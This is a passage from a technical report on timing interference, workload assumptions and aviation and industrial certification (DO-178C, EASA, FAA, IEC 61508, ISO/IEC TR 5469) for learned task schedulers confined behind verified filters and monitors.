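Dividing the cache usually helped, but never against heavy writing, and giving the tracker only a quarter of the cache made the slowdown much worse. One reason is that programs still share the memory controller, and a program with less cache goes to main memory more often, which adds traffic there. On a newer chip, the RK3588, the tracker never slowed by more than 10%.

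In the three-task example, task B finishes at 14 ms and its deadline is 20 ms, so every task can slow down by a factor of up to 1.43 before B misses its deadline. At the ratio of 1.34, B finishes at 18.8 ms. At 1.59, the tasks need 111% of the core, so no scheduler could meet every deadline.

With an undivided shared cache, many programs ran slowest when the interfering program's data just filled the cache, and ran faster again when the data outgrew it. Engineers who test only with the most aggressive interfering program they can write may therefore underestimate the slowdown.

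Small networks have an advantage here. Pradhan and colleagues found no interference when a program's data fitted in its core's private caches. Aurora's weights take 6 kilobytes as 32-bit numbers, and the smallest private caches hold 32 kilobytes. The two-layer network in C3, the certified congestion controller, needs about 260 kilobytes, which is too much for the private caches of the RK3588's smaller cores. With 8-bit weights it would need 65 kilobytes and would fit. A bound still has to include the time to reload the weights, because other code may have evicted them since the last decision. Aurora's weights fill 94 cache lines. If each line takes up to 200 nanoseconds to fetch while other cores are busy, reloading them adds up to about 19 microseconds.

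### What partitioning recovers

The clearest evidence that isolation works comes from a robot arm. In *Jiao*, Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the commands of a controller that runs 1,000 times a second on a chip with four Arm cores. In one ten-minute recording, the controller shared the system with camera and perception software. In the other, the team replayed the same workload but used a hypervisor (software that divides a machine into separate partitions) to separate the controller from the other software. Jitter is the difference between the length of a cycle and the median cycle length.

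| Measure | Shared | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of jitter | 12.6 µs | 1.95 µs |
| 99th percentile | 69.0 µs | 7.8 µs |
| 99.9th percentile | 101.0 µs | 13.2 µs |
| Largest | 321.5 µs | 32.8 µs |
| Cycles off by more than 50 µs | 2.04% | None |
| Cycles longer than 2 ms | None | None |

The improvement is large and would matter to anyone tuning a robot. But the system missed no cycle in either configuration, so the experiment does not show that isolation prevented a missed deadline. Delays longer than the largest one measured are also possible. If these longer delays happen independently, a ten-minute run without one is still consistent with up to 18 an hour at 95% confidence. Yen and colleagues tested one type of workload on one robot and expect the benefit to carry over to others.

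Limiting memory traffic addresses the contention that remains after cache partitioning. MemGuard and MemPol, research systems described by Pradhan and colleagues, use the processor's event counters to regulate each core's memory bandwidth. Suppose that three other cores may each make 1,000 memory accesses per millisecond, and that each access delays a hard task by at most 50 nanoseconds. The hard task then loses at most 150 microseconds in every millisecond. B needs up to 9.4 ms instead of 8, and if every task slows by the same proportion, B finishes at about 16.5 ms. This bound depends on the 50-nanosecond figure, which must be a maximum guaranteed by the manufacturer, not a typical value. Accelerators need a separate limit because they use the same memory but a core's counters don't record their accesses.

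Some designs remove the interference at its source. *MultiVic* (2025) is an experimental processor for neural networks in which every core has its own local memory. A separate core moves data in and out on a fixed timetable, so the cores cannot delay each other. The wiring became congested at 16 cores on the programmable chip used to test the design. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues note that certification costs usually limit safety-critical systems to four cores.

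A learned scheduler chooses which programs run side by side, which adds a problem that ordinary timing analysis does not have. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) calculates cache interference separately for each interfering task, so the execution-time bound for a hard task depends on which tasks run alongside it. A proof that holds for any output of the policy must therefore assume the worst combination the policy may choose. Engineers could make the bound somewhat tighter by having the filter block memory-heavy soft tasks while a hard task on another core has little slack.

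Timing weakens the case for confinement most, because the model may use up slack that the monitor calculated from wrong execution times. Keeping learned policies out of safety functions doesn't avoid the problem if the soft partition shares the chip, but under that approach the model can run on a separate computer. Programs written offline need no time for inference, though timing still depends on which tasks they choose to run alongside each other.

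One useful experiment would replace the learned policy with a program that searches for the most harmful sequence of permitted decisions, then compare the slowest response with the calculated bound. A single response above the bound would refute it, but confirming the bound requires a proof, which needs either documented worst-case memory delays or a chip that prevents interference. The seL4 developers lack the same kind of information.

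### Workloads the proof did not assume

Every schedulability proof assumes limits on how often tasks arrive and how long they run. The kernel can enforce some of these limits. If a fault makes a camera driver wake ten times too often, a budget stops it from delaying anything else. No scheduler can prevent the driver's own work from being late, however.

Soft tasks rarely come with such limits, and a learned policy can change the load it later has to handle. In the three-task example, soft tasks have 6 ms in every 20. Suppose a client sends a 2 ms request every 10 ms, which takes 4 ms in every 20, and resends any request whose answer is late. If a bad decision delays the requests for long enough, the load doubles to 8 ms. The queue then grows, every answer is late, and the client keeps resending. The fallback policy would also have only 6 ms, so switching to it would not help, and someone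 would have to discard the backlog.

Starvation is the best-documented failure of this kind. Dwivedi, whose proposal for Rust-based BPF programs includes a work-conservation proof, reports that starvation bugs in sched_ext schedulers turn up in production once or twice a month, and that some appear only on particular hardware. This suggests that tests on a few machines cannot rule out starvation, whether the policy is learned or handwritten. Engineers have written most sched_ext schedulers by hand, so these bugs are not evidence against learned policies in particular.

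Even a correct policy can leave its tasks waiting. Linux runs real-time tasks before those that sched_ext manages, so a busy real-time task can take the whole core. Righi (2025) listed this as an open problem in a conference presentation, *sched_ext*, with a mechanism called the deadline server as the intended fix. Until the kernel guarantees the policy some time on each core, a proof that every task runs within 100 ms has to assume that real-time tasks leave enough time for the others, which the policy cannot enforce.

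Kernel threads can starve in the same way. Costa's *Modernizing stalld with eBPF* describes a program for real-time Linux that watches for starving threads and briefly raises their priority, because essential ones could otherwise wait forever behind high-priority work. A boosted thread may delay a hard real-time task, so the proof's response-time calculation has to include the longest boost and how often boosts can occur.

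### Several learned policies on one machine

Advocates of learned operating systems want models to manage processor time, memory, storage and clock speed together. Each model's decisions then change the workload that the others must manage. For example, one policy might halve a core's clock speed when the core is less than 50% busy and restore it above 70%. Tasks that use 40% of the core at full speed would use 80% at half speed, so the clock speed would switch back and forth indefinitely. Execution times would repeatedly double and halve, and a learned scheduler on the same core would have nothing in its inputs to explain the change.

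The invariant condition extends to this case. With P₁ and P₂ as the permitted sets of two policies, engineers would have to prove:

for every s in I, every a₁ in P₁(s), every a₂ in P₂(s) and every w, step(s, a₁, a₂, w) is in I

If this holds, the system is safe whatever the two models do, and engineers can retrain either one without repeating the proof. However, each permitted set must allow for the worst action of the other model. In the three-task example, halving the clock speed would raise the load to 140%, so the clock policy's permitted set would have to exclude this option while the hard tasks are active.

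Proofs about trained models are much harder to combine. A theorem about one network that relies on how another behaves no longer applies once engineers retrain the other. Verifying both networks together over several decisions is a larger problem than verifying one small network over five decisions, which took hours.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A theorem about every input in a stated range covers inputs in that range that never appeared in training, and a theorem about any output holds whatever the model's input. Unfamiliar inputs do undermine evidence from samples, such as C3's percentages of proved cases. Murray's certificates have the same limit, since each covers only inputs close to one particular input.

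Performance has no such protection, so a scheduler tuned to one program, like the one MorphSched generated for Redis, may lose its advantage on another workload. A deployed model's decisions can also lead the system into states that the training data did not contain. Training in the live system would reduce this mismatch between training and deployment, but it would make the proof much harder.

Wrong assumptions about the workload weaken all four approaches, because each assumes the same limits on arrivals and execution times for hard real-time tasks. Proofs about the trained model are affected most, because their theorems about sequences of decisions also rely on assumptions about how the rest of the system responds. For policies produced offline, the proof usually still holds, but the policy may no longer provide its intended benefit.

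Production data could show how serious this is. A company could run a learned policy and a conventional one on similar groups of machines, with the same mix of hardware, and count how often a task waits longer than a stated bound. At Dwivedi's rate of one or two starvation bugs a month, the trial would not need to be very long. If the learned group ran for two months without one, the company could be 95% confident that the group's rate was below 1.5 a month, assuming that the bugs appear independently. The company would also have to record arrivals in both groups, because a policy that causes more repeated requests would otherwise seem to have happened to receive a heavier workload.

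## What aviation certification requires

Before an airliner can fly with a new computer, its maker has to convince an aviation authority that the software is safe enough for its purpose. The two most influential authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both accept the DO-178C standard, which *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes as the primary document for approving commercial aerospace software. An international committee wrote it for programs that people design in detail, so some of its objectives do not fit a trained policy. EASA, the FAA and industry are now working on extra rules for machine learning.

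### Requirements, tracing and coverage

The software's assurance level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives apply.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement, decision and condition |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | 69 | Every statement and decision |
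| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor, such as a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Most of the objectives concern the path from requirements to code. For the short scheduling program from the offline approach to the three-task example, a high-level requirement would be that B finishes within 20 ms. A low-level requirement would be that, when A is not ready, B runs if it is unfinished and has less than 1 ms of slack. An if-statement would implement this. Engineers record the links between the high-level requirements, the low-level requirements and the code in both directions, so a reviewer can trace any line of code to its requirement. If a line has no requirement, the team has to remove or justify it.

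The tests come from the requirements too. They cover abnormal conditions such as equipment failures and invalid inputs, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. For a scheduler, one such condition could be a task that never finishes.

Structural coverage then measures how much of the code those tests exercised. The if-statement for B has two conditions, "B is unfinished" and "slack is below 1 ms". At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Three tests are enough, one where both conditions hold and one for each condition failing alone. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

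DO-178C also lets software of different levels share a computer if the system keeps the components apart. The software that separates them must meet the requirements of the highest level among them. A scheduler that divides processor time between Level A flight controls and a Level D cabin display is therefore Level A software, even though it controls nothing on the aircraft directly.

### Where a trained policy fits

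*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and the avionics company Collins Aerospace, describes the main difficulties of certifying machine learning. Engineers can't trace a neural network's weights to requirements, because the weights come from training. Structural coverage also loses its purpose, because the code that runs a network is a few loops that use every weight on every input. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage without showing whether the network makes good decisions.

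Other objectives apply without change:

| DO-178C activity | Trained network |
|---|---|
| Planning, version control and quality assurance | Works as usual, with training data and weights also under version control |
| System requirements, such as deadlines | Works as usual |
| Low-level requirements that lead to the code | Works for the inference code but not for the weights |
| Worst-case time and stack use | Works, and is often easier than for other code |
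| Tests of normal and abnormal inputs | Possible, but they sample a much larger range of behaviour |
| Structural coverage | Easy to achieve but uninformative |

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also objects that networks are not deterministic, but neither this objection nor Omron's similar one applies to a frozen model. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace says the company freezes its models after training (quoted in Evans, *Certifying the Future*, 2025). The real problem is the missing link between requirements and weights.

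DO-178C has a category that seems suited to weights. Engineers can keep configuration values in a separate file, called parameter data, and verify it separately from the program. To do this, they must show that the program handles every valid file correctly and that they can verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. A proof that the inference code is memory-safe and finishes on time for all weights would help with the first condition. The original difficulty remains for the second, because the weights determine every decision the policy makes.

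Structural coverage is useful for a decision tree if engineers write the tree as nested if-statements. But a learned threshold such as "queue longer than 17" does not trace to a requirement. DO-178C permits derived requirements, which do not follow from a higher-level requirement, as long as the team explains each one and passes it to the safety assessment. Doing so might be practical for the 15 comparisons in a full tree of depth 4, but hardly for the 1,023 in a full tree of depth 10.

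An ordinary program that a language model wrote during development fits existing certification guidance best, because engineers can write requirements for it, trace its code and measure coverage in the usual way. Under EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, existing guidance still covers "traditional" software items, which do not contain a machine-learning model. A program found by search would seem to qualify as traditional software, regardless of the search method. A tree fitted to a network's decisions is harder to classify because it is a trained model.

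### What a proof can replace

DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a proof replace some reviews and tests. For example, engineers can prove that a function meets its low-level requirements instead of testing it on selected inputs. Airbus did this for some of the A380's software before the supplement appeared in 2011.

The supplement sets three basic conditions: the notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, the method must be sound, and engineers must state and justify every assumption. A verifier that treats a network's rounded arithmetic as exact would fail the second or third condition unless the team bounded the rounding error. A verifier that samples the network's outputs would fail the second outright.

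A proof about source code counts as evidence about the compiled program only if the team shows that compilation preserves the proven property. Some tests on the real hardware are always necessary, because a proof about software cannot show whether a timer chip behaves as its manual describes.

Replacing structural coverage takes more work. The team must show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the requirements are complete, that there are no unintended data flows, and that no unneeded code remains. Completeness is a serious obstacle for proofs about trained models, because complete requirements specify the right output for every input. A theorem that a network always scores A above B when A has less than 1 ms of slack does not specify what the network should do in any other situation.

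An any-output theorem avoids this problem because it concerns the filter, the kernel and the fallback, which are conventional software. Their requirements can be complete, since the filter's rule covers every output the model could produce. DO-333 already covers such proofs, so no authority would need a new rule to accept one.

### When proof tools need qualification

A proof also depends on the tool that produced it. Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification when it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody checks its output. The companion standard DO-330 defines five qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5.

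A tool that generates airborne code could put an error into the aircraft, so for Level A software it needs TQL-1 unless the team verifies its output. A proof tool can only miss an error, so it normally needs TQL-5. The requirement rises to TQL-4 at Levels A and B if the team also uses the result to skip a different activity. For example, a tool that proves the absence of arithmetic overflow would need TQL-4 if the team then removed overflow checks from the code.

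This arrangement favours tools whose results a smaller program can check. If a neural network verifier produces a proof and an independent checker confirms it, the team can qualify the checker instead of the verifier. The same reasoning applies to AI agents that write proofs. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation regulators that AI tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified may not require qualification". For the AI-written proof of the xv6 kernel, the proof assistant would therefore be the main tool to qualify.

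### Multicore processors

EASA's guidance AMC 20-193, published in 2022, covers computers with more than one active core and applies to software at Levels A to C. The FAA published a matching document in 2024.

Applicants must identify every way programs on different cores could interfere with each other, including through shared caches and memory, and verify that their countermeasures work. They must also show that the programs do not need more of any shared resource than the chip can supply, that each program has enough time to finish, and that the system handles processor failures safely. Their plans must disclose any dynamic software features they intend to use.

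A learned scheduler makes the timing evidence harder to collect. Normally, a team measures each program while everything else runs in its final configuration. Suppose a hard task has one of four cores to itself, and a learned policy fills the other three from ten soft tasks. The policy can choose 120 groups of three. Measuring every group would take a long time and could still miss the worst case, because the interference also depends on when each task starts.

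AMC 20-193 allows an easier route when the platform has robust partitioning, meaning that programs cannot affect each other's memory or timing beyond agreed limits. Engineers can then verify each program separately. The policy's choices would no longer matter for the hard real-time task, provided the limits hold for every group of tasks the policy can choose.

### EASA's learning assurance

Because training replaces part of the usual design work, EASA wants separate evidence about the training, which it calls learning assurance. Its 2024 concept paper defines this as work to establish that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The trained component must also meet its requirements and handle inputs that were not in its training data.

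Conventional projects follow a V-shaped process, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. EASA adds another V for machine learning, which makes the process a W. In the first V, the team sets requirements for the model, prepares the data, trains the model and verifies it. In the second, the team implements the trained model on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the applicant must document every change made to the model between the training computer and the aircraft, such as rounding the weights, and show that the change does not make the model worse.

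Applicants also have to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions the model must handle. For a scheduler, this could include queue lengths, waiting times and arrival rates. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA demands evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. Among other methods, EASA suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each.

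Testing a sample from each box works well for a policy with three inputs, since ten ranges per input give 1,000 boxes. Aurora, the learned network controller, has 30 inputs, which would give 10³⁰ boxes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that no finite set of tests can establish correctness over a whole input space, which is why researchers turned to formal verification. A verifier can check a property over a whole box at once, and sometimes over the entire domain of a small network. This would be stronger evidence than a sample from each box, but only for the property it proves.

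EASA has limited how critical the first machine-learning applications can be. For supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, it will initially accept only applications whose "AI/ML constituents do not include IDAL A or B" items. IDAL is the assurance level of a single item of hardware or software. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, the limit is Level D. EASA also excludes reinforcement learning, the usual method for training schedulers, and any model that is not "frozen" at approval.

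A team could try to work around the exclusion of reinforcement learning by using supervised learning to train a second network to copy a reinforcement-learned scheduler's decisions. But the team would then have to show that those decisions were correct labels, and the scheduler comes with no evidence of that.

Whether EASA accepts a confined policy could depend on what counts as part of the "constituent". EASA's definition includes the model and the conventional software needed to prepare its inputs and process its outputs. Suppose a Level D model ranks soft tasks and a Level A filter in the kernel protects the hard deadlines. If EASA counted the filter as output processing, the constituent would contain a Level A item and the application would fail. Engineers should therefore make the filter a separate part of the kernel and argue that the model can run without it.

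EASA's paper also says that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". In other systems, engineers can sometimes develop independent items to a lower assurance level than the function they support, because one item can compensate for an error in another. But using two networks that check each other would not lower the level required of either.

### Rules in preparation

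The concept paper is guidance rather than law. EASA published its first proposed regulation on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU AI Act. EASA describes the proposal as detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness". It covers systems that assist people or work with them, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) lists supervised and unsupervised learning as the methods in scope.

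The proposal keeps the limit on criticality and the ban on learning in operation. EASA told Halldale that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". A manufacturer can still retrain a model on the ground and submit the new version through a controlled change process. The ban therefore excludes a scheduler that adjusts its own weights in flight, but not one that uses a fixed model to choose among approved schedules.

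According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Until then, EASA can base conditions for individual projects on the concept paper.

In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment (EASA, 2026). It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge) and "advanced automation", in which a person may be remote or absent. This change is significant for learned schedulers because most use reinforcement learning and no person supervises their decisions. However, inclusion in a draft only shows that EASA has begun to work out what evidence it would want.

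mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes a possible concession. A system that makes flying safer overall could receive a one-level reduction in its required assurance, except where a failure could be catastrophic. A scheduler would have trouble qualifying, since better use of a processor does not in itself make a flight safer.

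Industry is writing a more detailed standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would add a machine-learning layer between the system-level standards and DO-178C, leaving DO-178C unchanged. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), EASA will probably accept compliance with it as a way to meet the coming rules.

The standard is late. In August 2025, the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026 and was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a study of reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027. The first edition would cover "Non-adaptive ML in supervised mode, and up to DAL C". It would exclude most learned schedulers because of how they are trained. The DAL C limit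 would also exclude all scheduling between partitions on a computer that hosts Level A or B software.

The draft definition of a machine-learning constituent may help with confinement because it includes only the models and the data processing "required for their execution". A filter that checks the model's output after inference is not needed to run the model, so this wording supports leaving the filter outside the constituent.

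### The FAA's position

The FAA has not proposed comparable general rules. It prefers to learn from individual projects, using existing procedures wherever they work. An applicant proposes how to show that a system is safe, and the FAA records the agreed method in a document called an issue paper.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Initial approvals will cover only learned AI, starting with low-criticality functions. EASA has reached similar limits in a different way.

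Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks ED-324 focuses too much on how a team develops a model and not enough on the finished product. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for the model's precision, behaviour, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to small changes in input, and coverage of the input domain. This gives formal verification a clearer purpose, because a proof that small measurement errors cannot change a scheduler's decision would be direct evidence about its sensitivity.

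The FAA has also funded research on a more flexible alternative. In a 2026 report, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply a method called Overarching Properties to an AI system that helps align an aircraft with a runway. The method replaces a fixed list of objectives with arguments for three properties: the team has defined the right behaviour, the product has that behaviour, and anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. An any-output theorem would fit the third property well. But the report is research, so applicants cannot assume the FAA would accept the same argument in a certification project.

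### Which AI level a scheduler belongs to

EASA also grades AI by how much authority the human user keeps. The 2024 concept paper has six grades:

| AI level | What the system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supports the gathering and analysis of information | Full |
| 1B | Supports the user's decisions | Full |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial |
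| 3A | Decides and acts, and the user can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable |

A scheduler makes decisions in microseconds and the kernel carries them out immediately, so no pilot could review them. Taken on its own, a learned scheduler matches Level 3B, "Non-supervised automatic decision and action implementation". A switch that let the pilot turn the policy off would not move it to Level 2, because that level requires the ability to intervene in the system's individual actions.

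However, the paper warns applicants to "avoid slicing the system into granular lower-level functions" when they choose a level, because the user "is not supposed to oversee or supervise" some of these functions and grading them separately could make the level too high. A scheduler is almost exactly this kind of function. Applicants should instead consider the tasks that the user performs with the whole system. A learned scheduler would then be part of a Level 1A system in a computer that displays weather information, and part of a Level 2A system in a computer that carries out a landing while the pilot watches.

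Applicants must also leave out tasks that belong to parts of the system without machine learning, which complicates this reading. If the scheduler is the only learned component, they must exclude the weather display and the landing, which conventional software handles. That leaves only scheduling, which involves no user.

EASA's newer Level 0 does not resolve the problem. EASA described it in its September 2026 conference paper as AI that gathers and analyses information "without direct end-user interaction and without link to decision-making". A model that only predicted how long tasks would run might come close, but a scheduler would use its predictions to make decisions. A model that chose the next task would clearly not fit that description.

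The warning about slicing is the most specific of these passages, so an applicant has a good case for using the whole system's level. But the paper also says, "In case of doubt, the applicant should assume the higher AI level". An engineer would need EASA's written agreement before relying on Level 1 or 2.

Level 3 lies outside both NPA 2025-07 and the 2024 concept paper, so the only guidance is Proposed Issue 03. In Halldale's article, a flight-school manager says that EASA doesn't expect to approve Level 3B systems until 2050, which looks too distant given the current pace of AI development. That draft may offer an alternative to human supervision. According to mefby, an independent system could take over oversight at Level 3. A verified runtime monitor could do this for a scheduler and, unlike a person, can react in time.

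At Levels 1 and 2, the scheduler would face fewer obstacles, but some objectives would make little sense. For example, pilots do not need an explanation of why one background task ran before another. Engineers and accident investigators might, so the computer should record the policy's inputs and decisions. In the three-task example, the policy makes 100 decisions a second, or 3.6 million in a ten-hour flight. Recording all 30 inputs for each decision, at 4 bytes per input, would take about 430 megabytes, which is manageable.

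The limit on criticality is a larger obstacle, whatever the AI level. It rules out using a learned policy to divide time between partitions when one of them is Level A or B. The policy could still schedule tasks inside a Level C or D partition, or rank soft tasks behind a verified filter. For the ranking, an any-output theorem would support the safety assessment by showing that no model decision can delay a more critical task.

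### What formal evidence has earned so far

No public record shows that an authority has given certification credit for a proof about a learned component. On certification more generally, *DEM* reported in January 2024 that neural networks had been discussed at Levels D and C, but none had reached Level A.

The best-documented agreement since then concerns a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose a Level D function, whose advice the pilot is free to ignore, mainly to test the approval process. After more than a year of work, the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how to show compliance. As evidence, Bezzecchi and colleagues list a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results, but they do not mention a proof.

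In a separate research project, ForMuLA, completed in 2023, EASA and Collins applied formal methods to a neural network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. EASA reports that the methods helped to check the network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended, but that the tools had to improve to handle larger models. The network supports maintenance on the ground, and the project was a demonstration rather than an application for approval.

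The best-known proofs about neural networks in aviation are research results. In 2017, the verifier Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The proofs showed that formal verification could be useful for a real aviation problem, but they did not certify the system.

EASA's current projects may lead to an approval with stronger evidence. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions an AI system for detecting air traffic that EASA might certify in early 2026. It is unclear whether EASA has certified it or whether the applicant offered any proofs.

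For a learned scheduler, formal proof is more likely to earn certification credit first for the conventional code around the model than for the model itself. A team could put the model in a Level D partition, prove under DO-333 that the kernel enforces the partition's limits, and support the model with data and tests, as Collins did. The proof would count toward the kernel's certification, and the model would need to meet only the Level D objectives.

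## What automotive, industrial and other certification requires

Outside aviation, the main functional safety standard for computers is IEC 61508. It covers industrial equipment such as presses and chemical plants, and the standards for cars, railways and machinery adapt its approach. The current edition dates from 2010.

### Whether IEC 61508 rules out a learned scheduler

Part 3 of the standard lists software techniques and grades each one for every SIL. Two entries in its table on software architecture seem to concern learned policies:

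| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. A team can still use the technique if it explains why and the assessor agrees.

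Read literally, neither entry covers ordinary scheduling. Fault correction means using AI to predict faults or respond to them. Dynamic reconfiguration means moving functions onto the remaining hardware when part of the system fails. A model that ranks soft tasks does neither, but one that moves tasks off a failing core could fall under both. However, some engineers read the first entry as a general judgement on AI, as Analog Devices does. A team should therefore settle the question with its assessor before starting work.

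A policy that keeps training in service is harder to certify. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, gives a robot's continued learning as an example of dynamic reconfiguration, because the weights change. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces this report without changes. The report also notes that both table entries are under review for future editions of the standard.

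Other entries in the same table affect a scheduler more directly, favouring fixed allocation of resources and schedules with a guaranteed maximum cycle or response time. A guide for assessors from CASS (2023), a scheme for assessing safety-related systems, suggests a time-triggered design or "well defined cyclic behaviour", with dynamic allocation restricted, for example to start-up. A model comes close to this design if it picks one of two verified timetables at the start of each 20 ms cycle, but not if it freely ranks tasks with hard deadlines.

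### Independence, tools and operating experience

IEC 61508 assigns all software on a computer the highest SIL present unless the team can show that the parts are independent. Suppose task A in the three-task example stops a press at SIL 3, and the soft tasks only write logs. Without evidence of independence, the logging software and the model that ranks it would both have to meet SIL 3. CASS expects separation of memory, processor time, input and output, and the operating system's own data structures. An any-output theorem about the kernel's budgets would cover processor time, but the team would also have to show, for example, that soft tasks cannot fill a queue that task A needs.

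The standard highly recommends formal methods for specifying SIL 4 software requirements. According to CASS, a team that uses a model checker to show that a design cannot deadlock can claim the highest of the standard's three grades of rigour for that part of the design evidence.

The standard also covers development tools. A class T2 tool, such as a static analyser, can miss a fault in the program but cannot introduce one. The output of a class T3 tool, such as a compiler, can become part of the running program. A language model that writes a scheduler therefore fits class T3, and a tool that proves properties of the scheduler fits T2. The team would normally need evidence that a T3 tool meets its specification, and nobody has that evidence for a language model. The standard alternatively lets the team control the effects of the tool's faults, and a proof about the generated program could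 be a large part of that.

A team can also justify existing software by its record in use, but this route suits learned policies poorly. A fleet of 10,000 machines could accumulate the 3,400 years of operation needed for SIL 3 in about four months, but only if the software stayed the same. CASS requires a numerical justification for combining hours from different releases, so each retraining could restart the count. Under CASS, the earlier use should also resemble the new one, which rules out most data-centre experience as evidence for an industrial press.

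### The third edition

A new edition of IEC 61508 is almost finished. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the software part as past its final vote but not yet published, with the proof returned on 13 November 2026. The new edition clarifies the requirements for formal methods throughout the software life cycle. It refers to a specification that IEC published in August 2024 on using mathematical and logical techniques to establish exact properties of software. It also adds requirements for offline tools, as well as an annex with guidance on data-driven systems.

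The list of changes does not mention the two table entries. IEC says that, for AI, the first part of the new edition clarifies the scope and refers readers to outside guidance. The new edition is therefore unlikely to specify what evidence a team with a learned scheduler should collect. IEC's 2025 draft looks more promising for confinement, because its contents list includes an annex on preventing interference between software elements on one computer, with separate sections on independence in space and in time.

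### Sorting AI by use and by available methods

ISO/IEC TR 5469 fills some of the gap with a classification scheme. It is guidance, so a product cannot be certified against it, but it gives a team and its assessor a common vocabulary. The scheme first sorts AI by how the system uses it:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions |
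| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but without automated decisions, as in some diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only in development, to produce a function that can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the resulting function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour |

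ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no adequate methods were known when the report appeared in January 2024. One component can span several classes. For example, the library that multiplies a network's weights may be Class I, while the trained network is Class II or III.

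At Level D, the technology's class does not matter, and the report allows learning in service. At every other level, learning must take place offline, and Class III technology has no accepted route to approval.

The four approaches fit into the scheme as follows:

| Approach | Likely level | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep learned policies out of safety functions | D | Proof or other strong evidence of isolation |
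| Confine the model to ranking soft tasks | D | The same, including control of the model's outputs |
| Confine a model that affects when hard tasks run | C, possibly A1 | Additional methods for the model, plus the verified filter |
| Prove properties of the trained model | A1 | Enough verification to keep the model out of Class III |
| Learn offline and ship ordinary code | B1 | Verification of the code that the model produced |

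The choice between Levels C and D is the hardest for confinement. Suppose the model chooses between the two timetables for the three-task system. Task B finishes at 14 ms in one and at 20 ms in the other. Both meet the deadline, so the model affects a hard task but does no harm. A team could argue that Level D applies because the filter controls the model's behaviour, but Level C is the more natural reading. The report's example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A model paired with a Simplex monitor does this, because worse decisions trigger the monitor more often.

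For a trained model, the class depends on how well engineers can analyse it. The Bureau of Indian Standards sometimes allows Class I treatment when engineers analyse and verify the learned parameters after training. A decision tree with 15 comparisons might qualify. Neural networks often do not, because their parameters are too complicated to understand. A formal proof could be one of the additional methods that place a small network in Class II, but the report does not specify how much the proof must cover.

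The scheme fits offline learning poorly. A large language model that writes a scheduling rule offline appears to be Class III, so at Level B1 it has no route to certification, just as if it ran in the brake controller. That would be an odd result for a three-line rule with a complete proof. The sensible answer is to count the proof as an additional method, which moves the model's use into Class II, but the assessor would have to accept this.

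### The successor to TR 5469

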